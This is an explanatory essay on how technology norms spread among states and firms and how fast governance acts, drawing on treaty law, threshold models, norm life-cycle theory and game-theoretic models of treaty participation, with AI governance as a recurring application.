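# Collective adoption of technology norms and the speed of governance

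## What collective adoption is and how the speed of governance is measured

Collective adoption of a technology norm is the process by which the companies, governments or scientists with a stake in a technology come to accept the same standard of conduct and expect one another to follow it. The standard may be set out in a treaty or a professional code, or exist only as a shared habit. The speed of governance is the time between the recognition of a hazard and a later point at which people have acted on it. This time varies widely. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), Chesterman (2026) gives the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of swift action and contrasts it with climate change, where scientists broadly agree about the problem but action remains difficult. Wide adoption could plausibly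 speed up governance by reassuring those who fear acting alone, or slow it down because adoption may take years to achieve.

### Norms, signatures and solutions

Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, defines a norm as political scientists usually do, as an expectation shared within a group about how a certain kind of actor should behave. Michelle Jurkovich, in *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, divides this definition into three parts: a sense that one ought to do something, a defined actor, and a specific action expected of that actor. "AI should be safe" has only the first part, while "A company that trains one of the most capable AI models must let outsiders test it before release" has all three. Finnemore calls the vaguer kind of statement a principle, and notes that governments often find principles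 easier to agree on because they leave room to fudge who must do what.

A norm also has to be shared, and no single party can make it so by announcing it. Finnemore gives the example of hacking foreign firms for commercial gain, which the United States condemned. A norm against it started to take shape only when China, the United Kingdom and other members of the G20 group of large economies signed on. Writing a standard into law does not guarantee that it is shared either. Finnemore's example here is Saudi Arabia, which has signed the international convention against discrimination towards women.

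Collective adoption means that enough of the relevant actors accept the same norm for each to expect the others to follow it. How many is enough depends on the technology. Five companies may be enough if only those five can build it, but if one country makes most of it, every other country could agree to the norm and that country's agreement might still be needed.

A governance solution is a rule or institution that in practice reduces the harm its makers were worried about. Several easily confused steps separate an agreed text from such a solution. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification agrees only to continue the process and to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to the treaty's obligations when it ratifies, and the interval gives the government time to win approval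 at home and pass the necessary laws. Compliance is a separate step that depends on what the state does after ratification.

Even full compliance may solve little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly keep their treaties, but argued that this is often because the treaties they write ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Russia's position under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases is a clear example. The protocol counted reductions from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had made its cuts before it promised them. Meyer uses this case in *How compliance understates effectiveness* to show how much the choice of base year matters. Conversely, a country can make large cuts without complying, as when it promises to halve its emissions but reduces them by 40%.

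### Stages of governance speed

In treaty law, "adoption" means only the formal act that fixes a treaty's wording, and it comes near the start of the process. At a conference, it normally requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting. States then sign and ratify the treaty, which usually enters into force once a set number have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by a certain category of state or impose a further waiting period, and some let states apply the terms provisionally in the meantime. The process can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, dates from 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Its 1986 sequel on treaties with international organisations had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

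A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of stage matters. Suppose trawlers start herding fish into their nets with loud underwater sound, and the noise turns out to kill young fish, which reduces every fleet's future catch.

| Stage | Year | Years since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists publish evidence of the harm | 2030 | 0 |
| Six national fishing associations pledge to keep the device off near spawning grounds (first norm) | 2031 | 1 |
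| A conference settles a treaty text and 60 states sign it | 2033 | 3 |
| The fortieth signatory ratifies and the treaty enters into force | 2041 | 11 |
| Countries owning nine tenths of the world's trawlers have joined | 2046 | 16 |
| Underwater microphones show that use has almost stopped | 2052 | 22 |

A diplomat could fairly call this quick, because 60 governments signed the treaty within three years of the warning. A fisher whose catch kept falling until 2052 would say it took 22 years. When the treaty entered into force, a third of its signatories had still not ratified it, and that share is its ratification gap at that date. A second treaty might take governments six years to sign but have nearly everyone complying by year eight. It would be slower than the first by signature but much faster by compliance, so a ranking of agreements by speed means little unless the reader knows which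 measure it uses.

The starting point is equally hard to define. If a lone biologist had raised the alarm in 2024 and nobody had listened, one could count from that warning and add six years to every figure in the table. Agreements that never reach a given stage also have no duration to report, so an average over those that did reach it will make the process look faster than it is.

### Why speed matters

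The classic reason for worrying about timing comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that society can steer a technology early on, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it. Chesterman gives examples of acting too early and acting too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are now struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of doing little.

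Collingridge thought that a society could ease the dilemma by keeping several technical options open and by preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, since mistakes are then easier to correct. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that forty years of experience refute the extreme version of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm through familiar channels, such as smoke from combustion, which regulators understand even when the machine is new. Parson judges that nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the worst case, has a remarkably good safety record because engineers built in layers of protection and a small number of competent operators ran the plants. But Parson also lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled badly, including risk from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. That is a fair description of general-purpose AI.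 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

The pacing problem concerns how fast technology changes relative to governance, whereas Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if technology changed slowly. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, uses the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between what technology makes possible and what governments can keep up with. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. His preferred remedy is "soft law", meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and other informal arrangements. These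 skip the slow middle rows of the table above, but they are harder to enforce, so it is unclear whether they reach the last row any sooner. One expert surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, disputed the claim that the lag is inevitable, calling it "an old argument and not universally true".

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) presents the most dramatic version of the pacing problem. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models rises about 2.5-fold and the research effort each unit of it can supply rises about ten-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals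 that of human researchers, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate. In their simple model, total research effort must rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress at the recent pace. They raise that requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratory experiments and equipment, which more thinking alone can't speed up. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold.

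If technical change accelerated, people and institutions would not speed up to match. To convey the effect, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technical change of the last century happening at its original pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. As a small real example of a fixed timetable, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 2020 held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results. The delay was possibly due in part to a rule that the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. They add that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even very capable AI might not shorten this much.

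All of this depends on AI matching human researchers across most of their work, and the growth figures are rough. According to the paper, AI could also partly solve this problem by brokering deals between rivals and helping each side check on the other. Still, if technology advanced ten times faster, the eleven years between warning and entry into force in the fishing example would span more than a century's worth of technical change.

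### Two claims about wide adoption

If time is short, people pressing for a rule need to know whether to wait until nearly everyone agrees to it. There are two claims to test.

One view is that wide adoption brings a solution sooner because it removes the fear of being undercut. A company that tests its product for an extra six months loses customers to a rival that does not, and a country with strict rules may lose firms to a laxer one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think mandatory safety testing for AI would probably need international agreement to be effective, since otherwise it could give an advantage to the countries that ignored it. On this view, cautious actors hold back mainly because others have not acted, and they will act quickly once others do.

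The other claim is that requiring wide adoption delays a solution, because the slowest or least willing party sets the pace. The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the idea its best-known form in 1980 as the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that where a measure needs the agreement of every significant party, the group can do only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, records a German general's version, in which the slowest ship sets the speed of the convoy. It also cites a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounted for 79% of the decision rules in actual use. Underdal's law is about how weak an agreement will be, not how late. Delay arises when the keener parties refuse to weaken the text and spend years trying to persuade the reluctant ones.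 Not every reluctant party has a veto, however, and the Kyoto Protocol entered into force without the United States.

The claims are compatible. Universal participation could speed up compliance even though waiting for everyone to join delays the start, and the net effect may vary by technology. Finnemore suggests a compromise in which a small, like-minded group agrees on a norm and then brings in others, at the risk that rival groups adopt competing norms.

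### When a promise is enough

The value of reassurance depends on what each party would do if it were sure of the others, and game theory has two standard models of this. In a version of the trawler example with only two countries, A and B, each can leave the device off or use it. The invented numbers below show the long-run value of the fishery, first to A and then to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B leaves it off | B uses it |
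|---|---|---|
| A leaves it off | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A uses it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B doesn't use the device, A gets 5 by using it and 3 by not using it. If B does use it, A gets 1 by using it and 0 by not using it. So A does better by using the device whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both use it and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if neither had.

If a country that leaves the device off also bans imports of fish caught with it, a partner that uses the device earns 2 instead of 5. The other payoffs don't change.

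| Assurance game | B leaves it off | B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves it off | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A uses it | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too (3 against 2). If B uses the device, A prefers to use it as well (1 against 0). If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and using the device is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. A therefore does better by holding back whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma the comparison is 3*p* against 4*p* + 1, so A does better by using the device whatever the value of *p*.

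So the claim that wide adoption speeds up governance is strongest in the assurance game, where A needs only a believable promise from B. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would welcome the promise but still use the device, so only a change in the payoffs, such as the import ban, will help. With many countries, this temptation becomes free riding, in which a country benefits from others' restraint without showing any itself.

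The assurance game also shows why negotiators ask for wide adoption, and how doing so can delay an agreement. A treaty that binds nobody until both countries have ratified it spares A the risk of ending up with 0, so A can ratify without having to trust B. But while B hesitates, both countries keep using the device and getting 1. Among a hundred countries, some will hesitate longer than others. One may be ready to move after five others have, and another only after sixty. Whether the early movers are enough to bring in the rest depends on how those thresholds are distributed.

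## How adoption by some leads to adoption by others

The first few countries to accept a norm may draw in all the others or none, depending on how many countries each hesitant government wants to see move first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the standard model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

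Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first broken window brings in the second person, those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins in. He remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

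### Small differences in thresholds

In each round, people take part if their threshold is no higher than the share who had acted by the previous round. Granovetter writes this as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by round *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less. The process stops when nobody new joins in a round.

The equation also shows how long a cascade takes. In the first crowd, one person joins per round, so the riot takes 100 rounds to reach everyone. If we round every threshold down to the nearest ten, ten people have a threshold of 0, ten have 10, and so on. The riot then reaches everyone in ten rounds, even though the average threshold has fallen only from 49.5 to 45.

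Thresholds that follow a bell curve are more realistic, and the results are just as erratic. Granovetter set the average threshold at 25% and varied the spread (the standard deviation). Up to a spread of about 12.2 points, no more than about 6% of people end up acting. Just above that, nearly everyone does. With a spread of 12, the cascade stops at 4%. With a spread of 13, the share of people acting after each round is 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and 100%. Someone watching in round eight would have seen slow growth to 16%, but three rounds later almost everyone would be acting.

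The group that stalled at 4% also has a tipping point. If campaigners persuaded a few more members and adoption reached 9%, the rest would follow without further persuasion. In a group with an average threshold of 40% and a spread of 10 points, the tipping point would be about 37%. The tipping point depends on the group and can't be worked out from the average threshold alone.

Chance and friendship make forecasting harder still. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%. In 37% of draws, nobody is willing to start, and in another 14%, one person starts and nobody is ready to follow. People may also give more weight to their friends. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 out of 100 people have acted, including 15 of their 20 friends. If friends count double, the total becomes 63 out of 120, or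 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendship can also stop the spread, because the next person who would have joined may have friends who haven't acted. When Granovetter added friendships to simulations of the crowd that had all rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested how much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Their simulated people made mistakes about 3% of the time on average. With an average threshold of 25, a spread of 12.2 and no mistakes, a quarter of the 100-person groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With mistakes, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds, because people who acted too early filled the gaps between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, but groups of ten stayed highly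 unpredictable. Governments seldom join treaties by mistake, but an election or a new minister could have a similar effect. If the result carries over, adoption of a norm would be harder to forecast among a handful of AI companies than among nearly two hundred states.

### The life cycle of a norm

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink studied how campaigners and governments change one another's minds, and their paper *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the spread of a norm into three stages.

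| Stage | Who drives it | Motive | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism and belief in the cause | Persuading a first group of states |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted, international organisations and campaign networks | Governments' desire for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Praise, censure, sanctions and rewards |
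| Internalisation | Professions and officials | People take the norm for granted | Training and habit |

The Swiss banker Henry Dunant is an example of a norm entrepreneur. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty to protect the wounded and medical staff in war. Once states had signed the first Geneva Convention, the committee's work shifted to helping governments teach the rules to their soldiers, and to collecting and publicising information about violations.

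Their best evidence that adoption speeds up between the first two stages is women's suffrage. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention, an early women's rights meeting in the United States. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Before 1930, no country had granted women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but after that countries did so even without such pressure.

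Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states have adopted it. The twenty states of 1930 were about a third of those then in existence. The 60 states that supported a ban on landmines by May 1997 were also about a third, and most of the world signed a ban shortly afterward. Two cases are thin support for a general rule, and Finnemore and Sikkink call the hypothesis tentative. They say that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will. Under the threshold model, there is no reason to expect the same fraction every time.

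It also matters which states adopt. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's goal is compromised without it. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because both produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. They add that a state can be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. South Africa's support mattered because other governments followed it, but a large producer's support matters even if no others follow, because its own conduct is much of the problem. The landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

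Some norms seem to spread more easily than others. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms do, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. The temperance campaign against alcohol never reached a tipping point, although many of its organisers had also campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage. Norms against smoking and drinking gained strength later, when people learned about second-hand smoke and harm to unborn children. A campaigner against the fishing device in the earlier example would find it harder to make a case, since the victims are young fish and the human loss comes years later.

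They also suggest that norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century. Women's suffrage took about eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, while the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty. They credit better communications and the growth of international organisations, which give campaigners more places to press their case. But this compares two successes and leaves out the many norms that never reached a tipping point, and they concede that the evidence is inconclusive.

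### Why one government's choice affects another's

Campaigning is only one reason adoption spreads. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), the opening article of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, distinguishes four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. *The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins 2004) uses two broader categories: earlier adoptions may change what others gain by adopting, or give them information about those gains.

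The cost of switching can fall as more countries adopt a norm. If twenty fishing nations give up the underwater sound device, equipment makers have a reason to develop better quiet nets, and the twenty-first nation pays less to switch. Pressure from customers can also grow, because each country that bans imports of fish caught with the device closes another market to the fleets still using it. A powerful ally can also press a country to adopt by offering aid or threatening to withdraw it, though Simmons and colleagues point out that the more a weaker country resists, the more the stronger one must spend on incentives and enforcement.

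Competition can work against a norm, however. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict regulation can last while rival economies all maintain it, then collapse when one loosens its rules and attracts investment. The cascades above also assume that each adoption makes the next more attractive, but a country in a prisoner's dilemma gains by free riding however many others adopt the norm, so their restraint alone would not lead it to join them.

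Governments may also learn from early adopters, for example by seeing whether their catches recover. This works best when results are quick and visible. Governments learn less from a norm against a rare disaster, since ten years without one might mean that the norm is working or that the hazard was never serious. They can also be misled by each other's decisions. Suppose three countries ban the device and a fourth follows them despite its own biologists' doubts. A fifth then sees four bans, although the fourth added no new evidence. A norm could spread fast this way even if it is the wrong one, and Simmons and colleagues note that this kind of herd behaviour can leave everyone worse off.

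A government that has learned nothing about the hazard may still adopt a norm because its leaders want foreign governments, or their own citizens, to think well of them. Since a signing ceremony is easier to see than what trawlers do at sea, this concern for reputation may speed up signatures more than compliance. A government may also imitate a country it admires or resembles, which requires even less thought.

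These mechanisms predict different patterns of adoption. If governments are learning, adoption should follow measurable success elsewhere. If they are competing, it should spread among trade rivals, and if they are being coerced, it should spread among countries that depend on whoever applies the pressure. If they are imitating, they should follow their peers whether or not the policy has worked. Simmons and Elkins found that governments' decisions to open or restrict their economies followed those of their economic competitors and their cultural peers. They interpret the influence of cultural peers as learning from suitable models, although imitation could also explain it.

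The overall shape of the adoption curve is less informative. Simmons and colleagues show that privatisation, financial openness and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve in the 1980s and 1990s, starting slowly, rising rapidly and then levelling off. The threshold model with a spread of 13 produces a similar curve without any assumption about motives.

### Is the account circular?

One objection to explaining conduct by norms is that the conduct may be the only evidence for the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink write that slavery would have been impossible if slaveholders and many others had not thought it appropriate. Wikisum's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes, calls this claim a "gross tautology", because slavery itself seems to be the evidence that people held this belief.

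Finnemore and Sikkink avoid circular reasoning by looking for norms in what governments say to justify themselves. When the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, even though it was breaking that norm. A researcher can therefore establish that a norm exists before investigating whether anyone obeys it. This works well for norms, but the tipping point is more vulnerable to circularity. If historians date it by when adoption sped up, it cannot also explain the acceleration. A real test would estimate governments' thresholds beforehand and predict the outcome, or deliberately vary the number of early adopters, as laboratory experiments do.

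In Granovetter's first example, all 100 people in a crowd riot, but the model does not require them to share a belief about rioting. The last person may dislike it and join only because 99 others have. Similarly, a treaty with 150 members may include many governments that joined because staying out had become awkward, and some of them might leave if others did.

The Wikisum notes also question whether international pressure is needed to explain the later stages. Voters who won a norm at home might elect politicians who press other countries to adopt it. The suffrage record does not rule this out, since countries that adopted suffrage after 1930 without domestic pressure may still have been responding to domestic politics in earlier adopters.

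### Disputes after adoption

Critics also object that the life cycle makes progress look too orderly, as though the argument were over once governments had accepted a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms don't always complete the cycle, but they mostly mean norms that fail early. Jarvis (2025), in *Failure through Consensus Building*, describes a norm that weakened after governments had adopted it. The Responsibility to Protect, which UN members accepted in 2005, holds that each state must protect its people from mass atrocities, that other states should help it do so, and that they should act collectively if it manifestly fails. Governments still endorse the norm in speeches. Jarvis argues that keeping this consensus has helped to weaken the norm, because governments have done so by emphasising prevention and state sovereignty and playing down collective action, the part most likely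 to constrain them.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue against more pessimistic critics that norms usually survive challenges in altered form. They examine four supposedly dead norms, including those against torture and the use of mercenaries, and conclude that states had modified or replaced them, or that the norms had become obsolete. In their view, compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength because norms can survive a great deal of violation. Even if they are right, a governance solution has to reduce harm, and a norm that is often violated may do little to achieve that.

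Panke and Petersohn argue that a precise norm is at risk of dying out when its challengers are stronger than its defenders and its wider setting is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. In their account, vague norms in stable settings survive. If they are right, the clear wording that helps a norm spread could also make it less likely to last, which matters for rules about a technology that changes every few months.

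### When great powers object

Petrova (2019) argues in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* that opposition from the most powerful countries can sometimes help a norm cascade start. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions both gained support quickly while the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Her conference paper, *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, explains that this opposition gave smaller countries a chance to stand out. African and Latin American governments could show independence and humanitarian leadership by supporting a ban that a superpower was resisting, and campaigners encouraged them to compete for that role. In her account, praise for leaders drove the early cascade more than shaming of laggards or imitation of peers did.

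Petrova also places the tipping point earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink do. In the article's supplementary data, she counts about 30 supporting states in each case at the time a leading government announced separate treaty talks. For landmines, 29 states, or 15% of the total, supported a treaty in April 1996. Support had taken twenty months to grow from 4 states to 29, and twenty months later 122 states signed the treaty. The comparison is imperfect because her early figures are for statements of support and the last is for signatures. Still, adoption seems to have accelerated well before a third of states had expressed support.

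Her argument is compatible with the broad form of the life cycle, since Finnemore and Sikkink allowed that a cascade could proceed without every critical state and listed esteem among governments' motives. She adds a reason to join that depends on a powerful state staying out. This reason probably does not apply everywhere. Both of her main cases are weapons that visibly maimed civilians and that many ordinary countries could renounce. Where only two or three powers can build a technology, smaller countries adopting a norm would reduce little harm unless it also changed what those powers did.

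## Why states and firms hold out, and what agreement rules change

A government that sincerely accepts a norm may still stay out of the treaty that contains it because it is tempted to free ride. No world government can make it join, so a treaty survives only if each member prefers belonging to leaving. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) concludes that these treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) reaches a similar result with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

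### Why a treaty may stop at four members

Suppose 100 identical states could each give up a harmful technology. A state that gives it up loses 3.5, but every state, itself included, gains 1. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 2.5. If all 100 act, each gains 100 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 96.5.

This is a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, because a state saves 2.5 by carrying on as before, whatever the others do. Barrett assumes that treaty members choose whatever is best for them as a group and then keep their word, while non-members do as they please.

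| Members | Payoff to each if all members show restraint | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 96.5 | 99 |

Three members would lose by restraining themselves, so they don't. Four members who restrain themselves gain 0.5 each. If one of the four left, the other three would stop, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5, so all four stay. A fifth member does better by leaving. The other four still gain from restraint and will continue, so the leaver gets 4 without restraining itself, instead of the 1.5 it would get by staying.

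The treaty therefore stops at four members, who get 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders get 4 each. The total is 386, or 4% of the 9,650 that full cooperation would produce. Barrett adds that if states chose one after another, the first 96 would stay out and the last four would join. A state thus gains by refusing early and leaving the work to those that decide last, whereas in Granovetter's crowd each person who acts brings others closer to acting.

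In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit that one state's restraint gives each state. If restraint cost 50.5 instead of 3.5, 51 states would join and achieve about half of the possible gain. If it cost 99.5, all 100 would join, but each would be only 0.5 better off. Barrett concludes that states cooperate least when they would gain most from cooperating.

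States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later, but Barrett allows only punishments that the punishers would still want to carry out when the time came. This excludes a threat to abandon restraint for good if anyone broke the treaty. A state that believed the threat would comply, but once someone had cheated, all 100 states would gain by dropping it and starting again. The best punishment he finds requires the offender to show restraint for a period while the others do not. In a world of four states, each punisher gets 1 during that period, which is better than the usual 0.5. In a world of five, each gets 1 instead of the usual 1.5 and would rather forgive, so the limit is again four states.

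Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states keep their treaties because the treaties require little, which they blame on weak enforcement. Barrett thinks free riding may be the greater obstacle. He reasons that cheating harms the other members no more than leaving does, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating.

### How far the small number can be trusted

The result also holds when the cost of restraint is not fixed. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the theory, describes a common model in which each further cut costs more than the last and larger groups require more of each member. In a simple version with four members, each gets 4.5 but could get 6 by leaving. With three members, staying and leaving are equally good, so at most three will join, however high the costs or benefits.

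Real treaties often have far more members than that, and economists have offered several explanations, one of which is foresight. The table above assumes that a state thinking of leaving a group of five or more expects the others to stay. Suppose instead that states can leave but never return, and that each works out who would leave next. A group of eight is then stable, because if one state left, three more would follow, leaving four, and the first to leave would get 4 instead of 4.5. By the same reasoning, every multiple of four is stable, including 100, but a group of 99 would shrink to 96. So the same costs and benefits can support a treaty of four or a universal one, depending on what states expect to happen after a departure.

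Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, attribute the small number of signatories to the particular formulas economists had chosen for costs and benefits. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, drop the assumption that governments have consistent aims. In their model, politicians want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more while in office. More countries then sign a treaty, because the treaty can restrain a government's own later conduct as well as its neighbours'.

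The states in the example are also identical, unlike real states. A large country that gained 4 from its own restraint and lost 3.5 would restrain itself without a treaty. Barrett thinks the ozone layer was a similar case, because industrial countries stood to gain so much that each would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals anyway. But Harstad reports that differences between countries often reduce the number willing to join an agreement, although payments to reluctant countries can help.

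### A treaty that binds nobody until everyone joins

A minimum-participation clause could let the treaty take effect only when all 100 states have joined. If 99 have joined, the last state gets 96.5 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, because the treaty never starts without it. It cannot free ride, provided it believes that the other 99 will respect the clause.

If the last state refuses to join, the other 99 get 0 each by doing nothing, but 95.5 each by dropping the clause that requires everyone to join and going ahead without it. The last state expects them to go ahead, which would give it 99, so it refuses. The threat to do nothing is credible only if something stops the 99 from amending the treaty or signing a new one among themselves. Otherwise, the largest minimum the states would stick to is four, because if one of the four refused, the other three wouldn't want to go ahead anyway.

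Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require. He thinks this suggests that such clauses mostly help willing states coordinate and do little to deter free riders.

A clause requiring everyone to join also exposes the treaty to ordinary delays. If each state independently has a 99% chance of ratifying within ten years, the chance that all 100 will do so is only about 37%. A minimum of 60 members would almost certainly be met in that time, but it would allow 40 states to free-ride, each with a payoff of 60 while members got 56.5. States might then hold back, hoping others would fill the 60 places.

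### Penalties for staying out

Suppose members instead restrict trade with outsiders, so that each non-member loses 0.05 for every member. If *m* other states have joined and are showing restraint, one more state gets (*m* + 1) − 3.5 = *m* − 2.5 by joining and *m* − 0.05*m* by staying out. Joining is better when 0.05*m* is greater than 2.5, that is, when more than 50 others have joined.

If 20 other states have joined, a state gets a payoff of 17.5 by joining and 19 by staying out. If 60 have joined, it gets 57.5 by joining and 57 by staying out. If all the others have joined, it gets 96.5 by joining and 94.05 by staying out, so a universal treaty is stable. Unlike in the earlier versions, members don't need to threaten to resume the harmful conduct.

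Like the import ban in the fishing example, the penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But every state now has the same threshold for joining, and none will go first. The treaty could still stall at four members, because the fifth state would get 1.5 by joining and 3.8 by staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit such as a stable climate creates, at best, a coordination game, which countries can still fail to solve.

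A minimum-participation clause becomes much more useful here. If the treaty takes effect only when 52 states have joined, no state risks restraining itself while too few others do. Once the treaty is in force, the penalty gives the remaining 48 a reason to join. In this case, waiting for a slight majority could bring universal adoption sooner than waiting for all 100, which would let one slow parliament delay everyone else.

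The number of early members needed depends on the size of the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 0.1 lowers the tipping point from 50 to 25. Halving it to 0.025 raises the tipping point to 100, which is impossible because each state has only 99 others to follow. These figures assume that states lose nothing by imposing the penalty, but a country that stops trading with outsiders loses business, and the outsiders may retaliate. Barrett warns that a penalty large enough to deter free riding may be too costly to be credible.

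The ozone treaty banned members from trading the chemicals it controlled with non-members. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, each new member shrank the refrigerant market open to non-members, until they had little choice but to join. Trade ties may also affect how quickly countries ratify. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the ozone treaty's later amendments sooner, especially if those agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. They suggest that governments hurried to protect their gains from trade.

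### Holding out for better terms

Governments that want a treaty usually disagree about what it should contain, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that only one treaty is on offer. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this in two stages. Two states first bargain over the terms and then have to keep to them.

In the fishing example, the two countries agree to give up the sound device but disagree about which of two possible texts should set how they share the larger catch. Each country would gain 6 a year under the text it prefers, 5 under the other, and nothing while they argue. Either could settle the matter today by giving in, but each may wait in case the other gives in first.

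The longer a treaty will last, the more reason a country has to hold out for the terms it prefers. Suppose it loses 5 units for each further year of waiting, and winning brings it 1 extra unit a year for as long as the treaty lasts. Winning is then worth 5 units in total under a five-year treaty and 50 under a fifty-year one, if we ignore that governments care less about distant benefits.

In the version of Fearon's model where the treaty has no end date, the average time to agreement is *P*/(*rL*) if the countries don't settle at once. *P* is the extra amount a country gets each year from its preferred text, here 1. *L* is what the two countries together lose each year by not accepting their less preferred texts, here 5 + 5 = 10. The discount rate *r* measures how much less a government values a benefit for each year it waits. At a rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. At 5%, it is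 two years, and the chance of settling within the first year falls from 63% to 39%.

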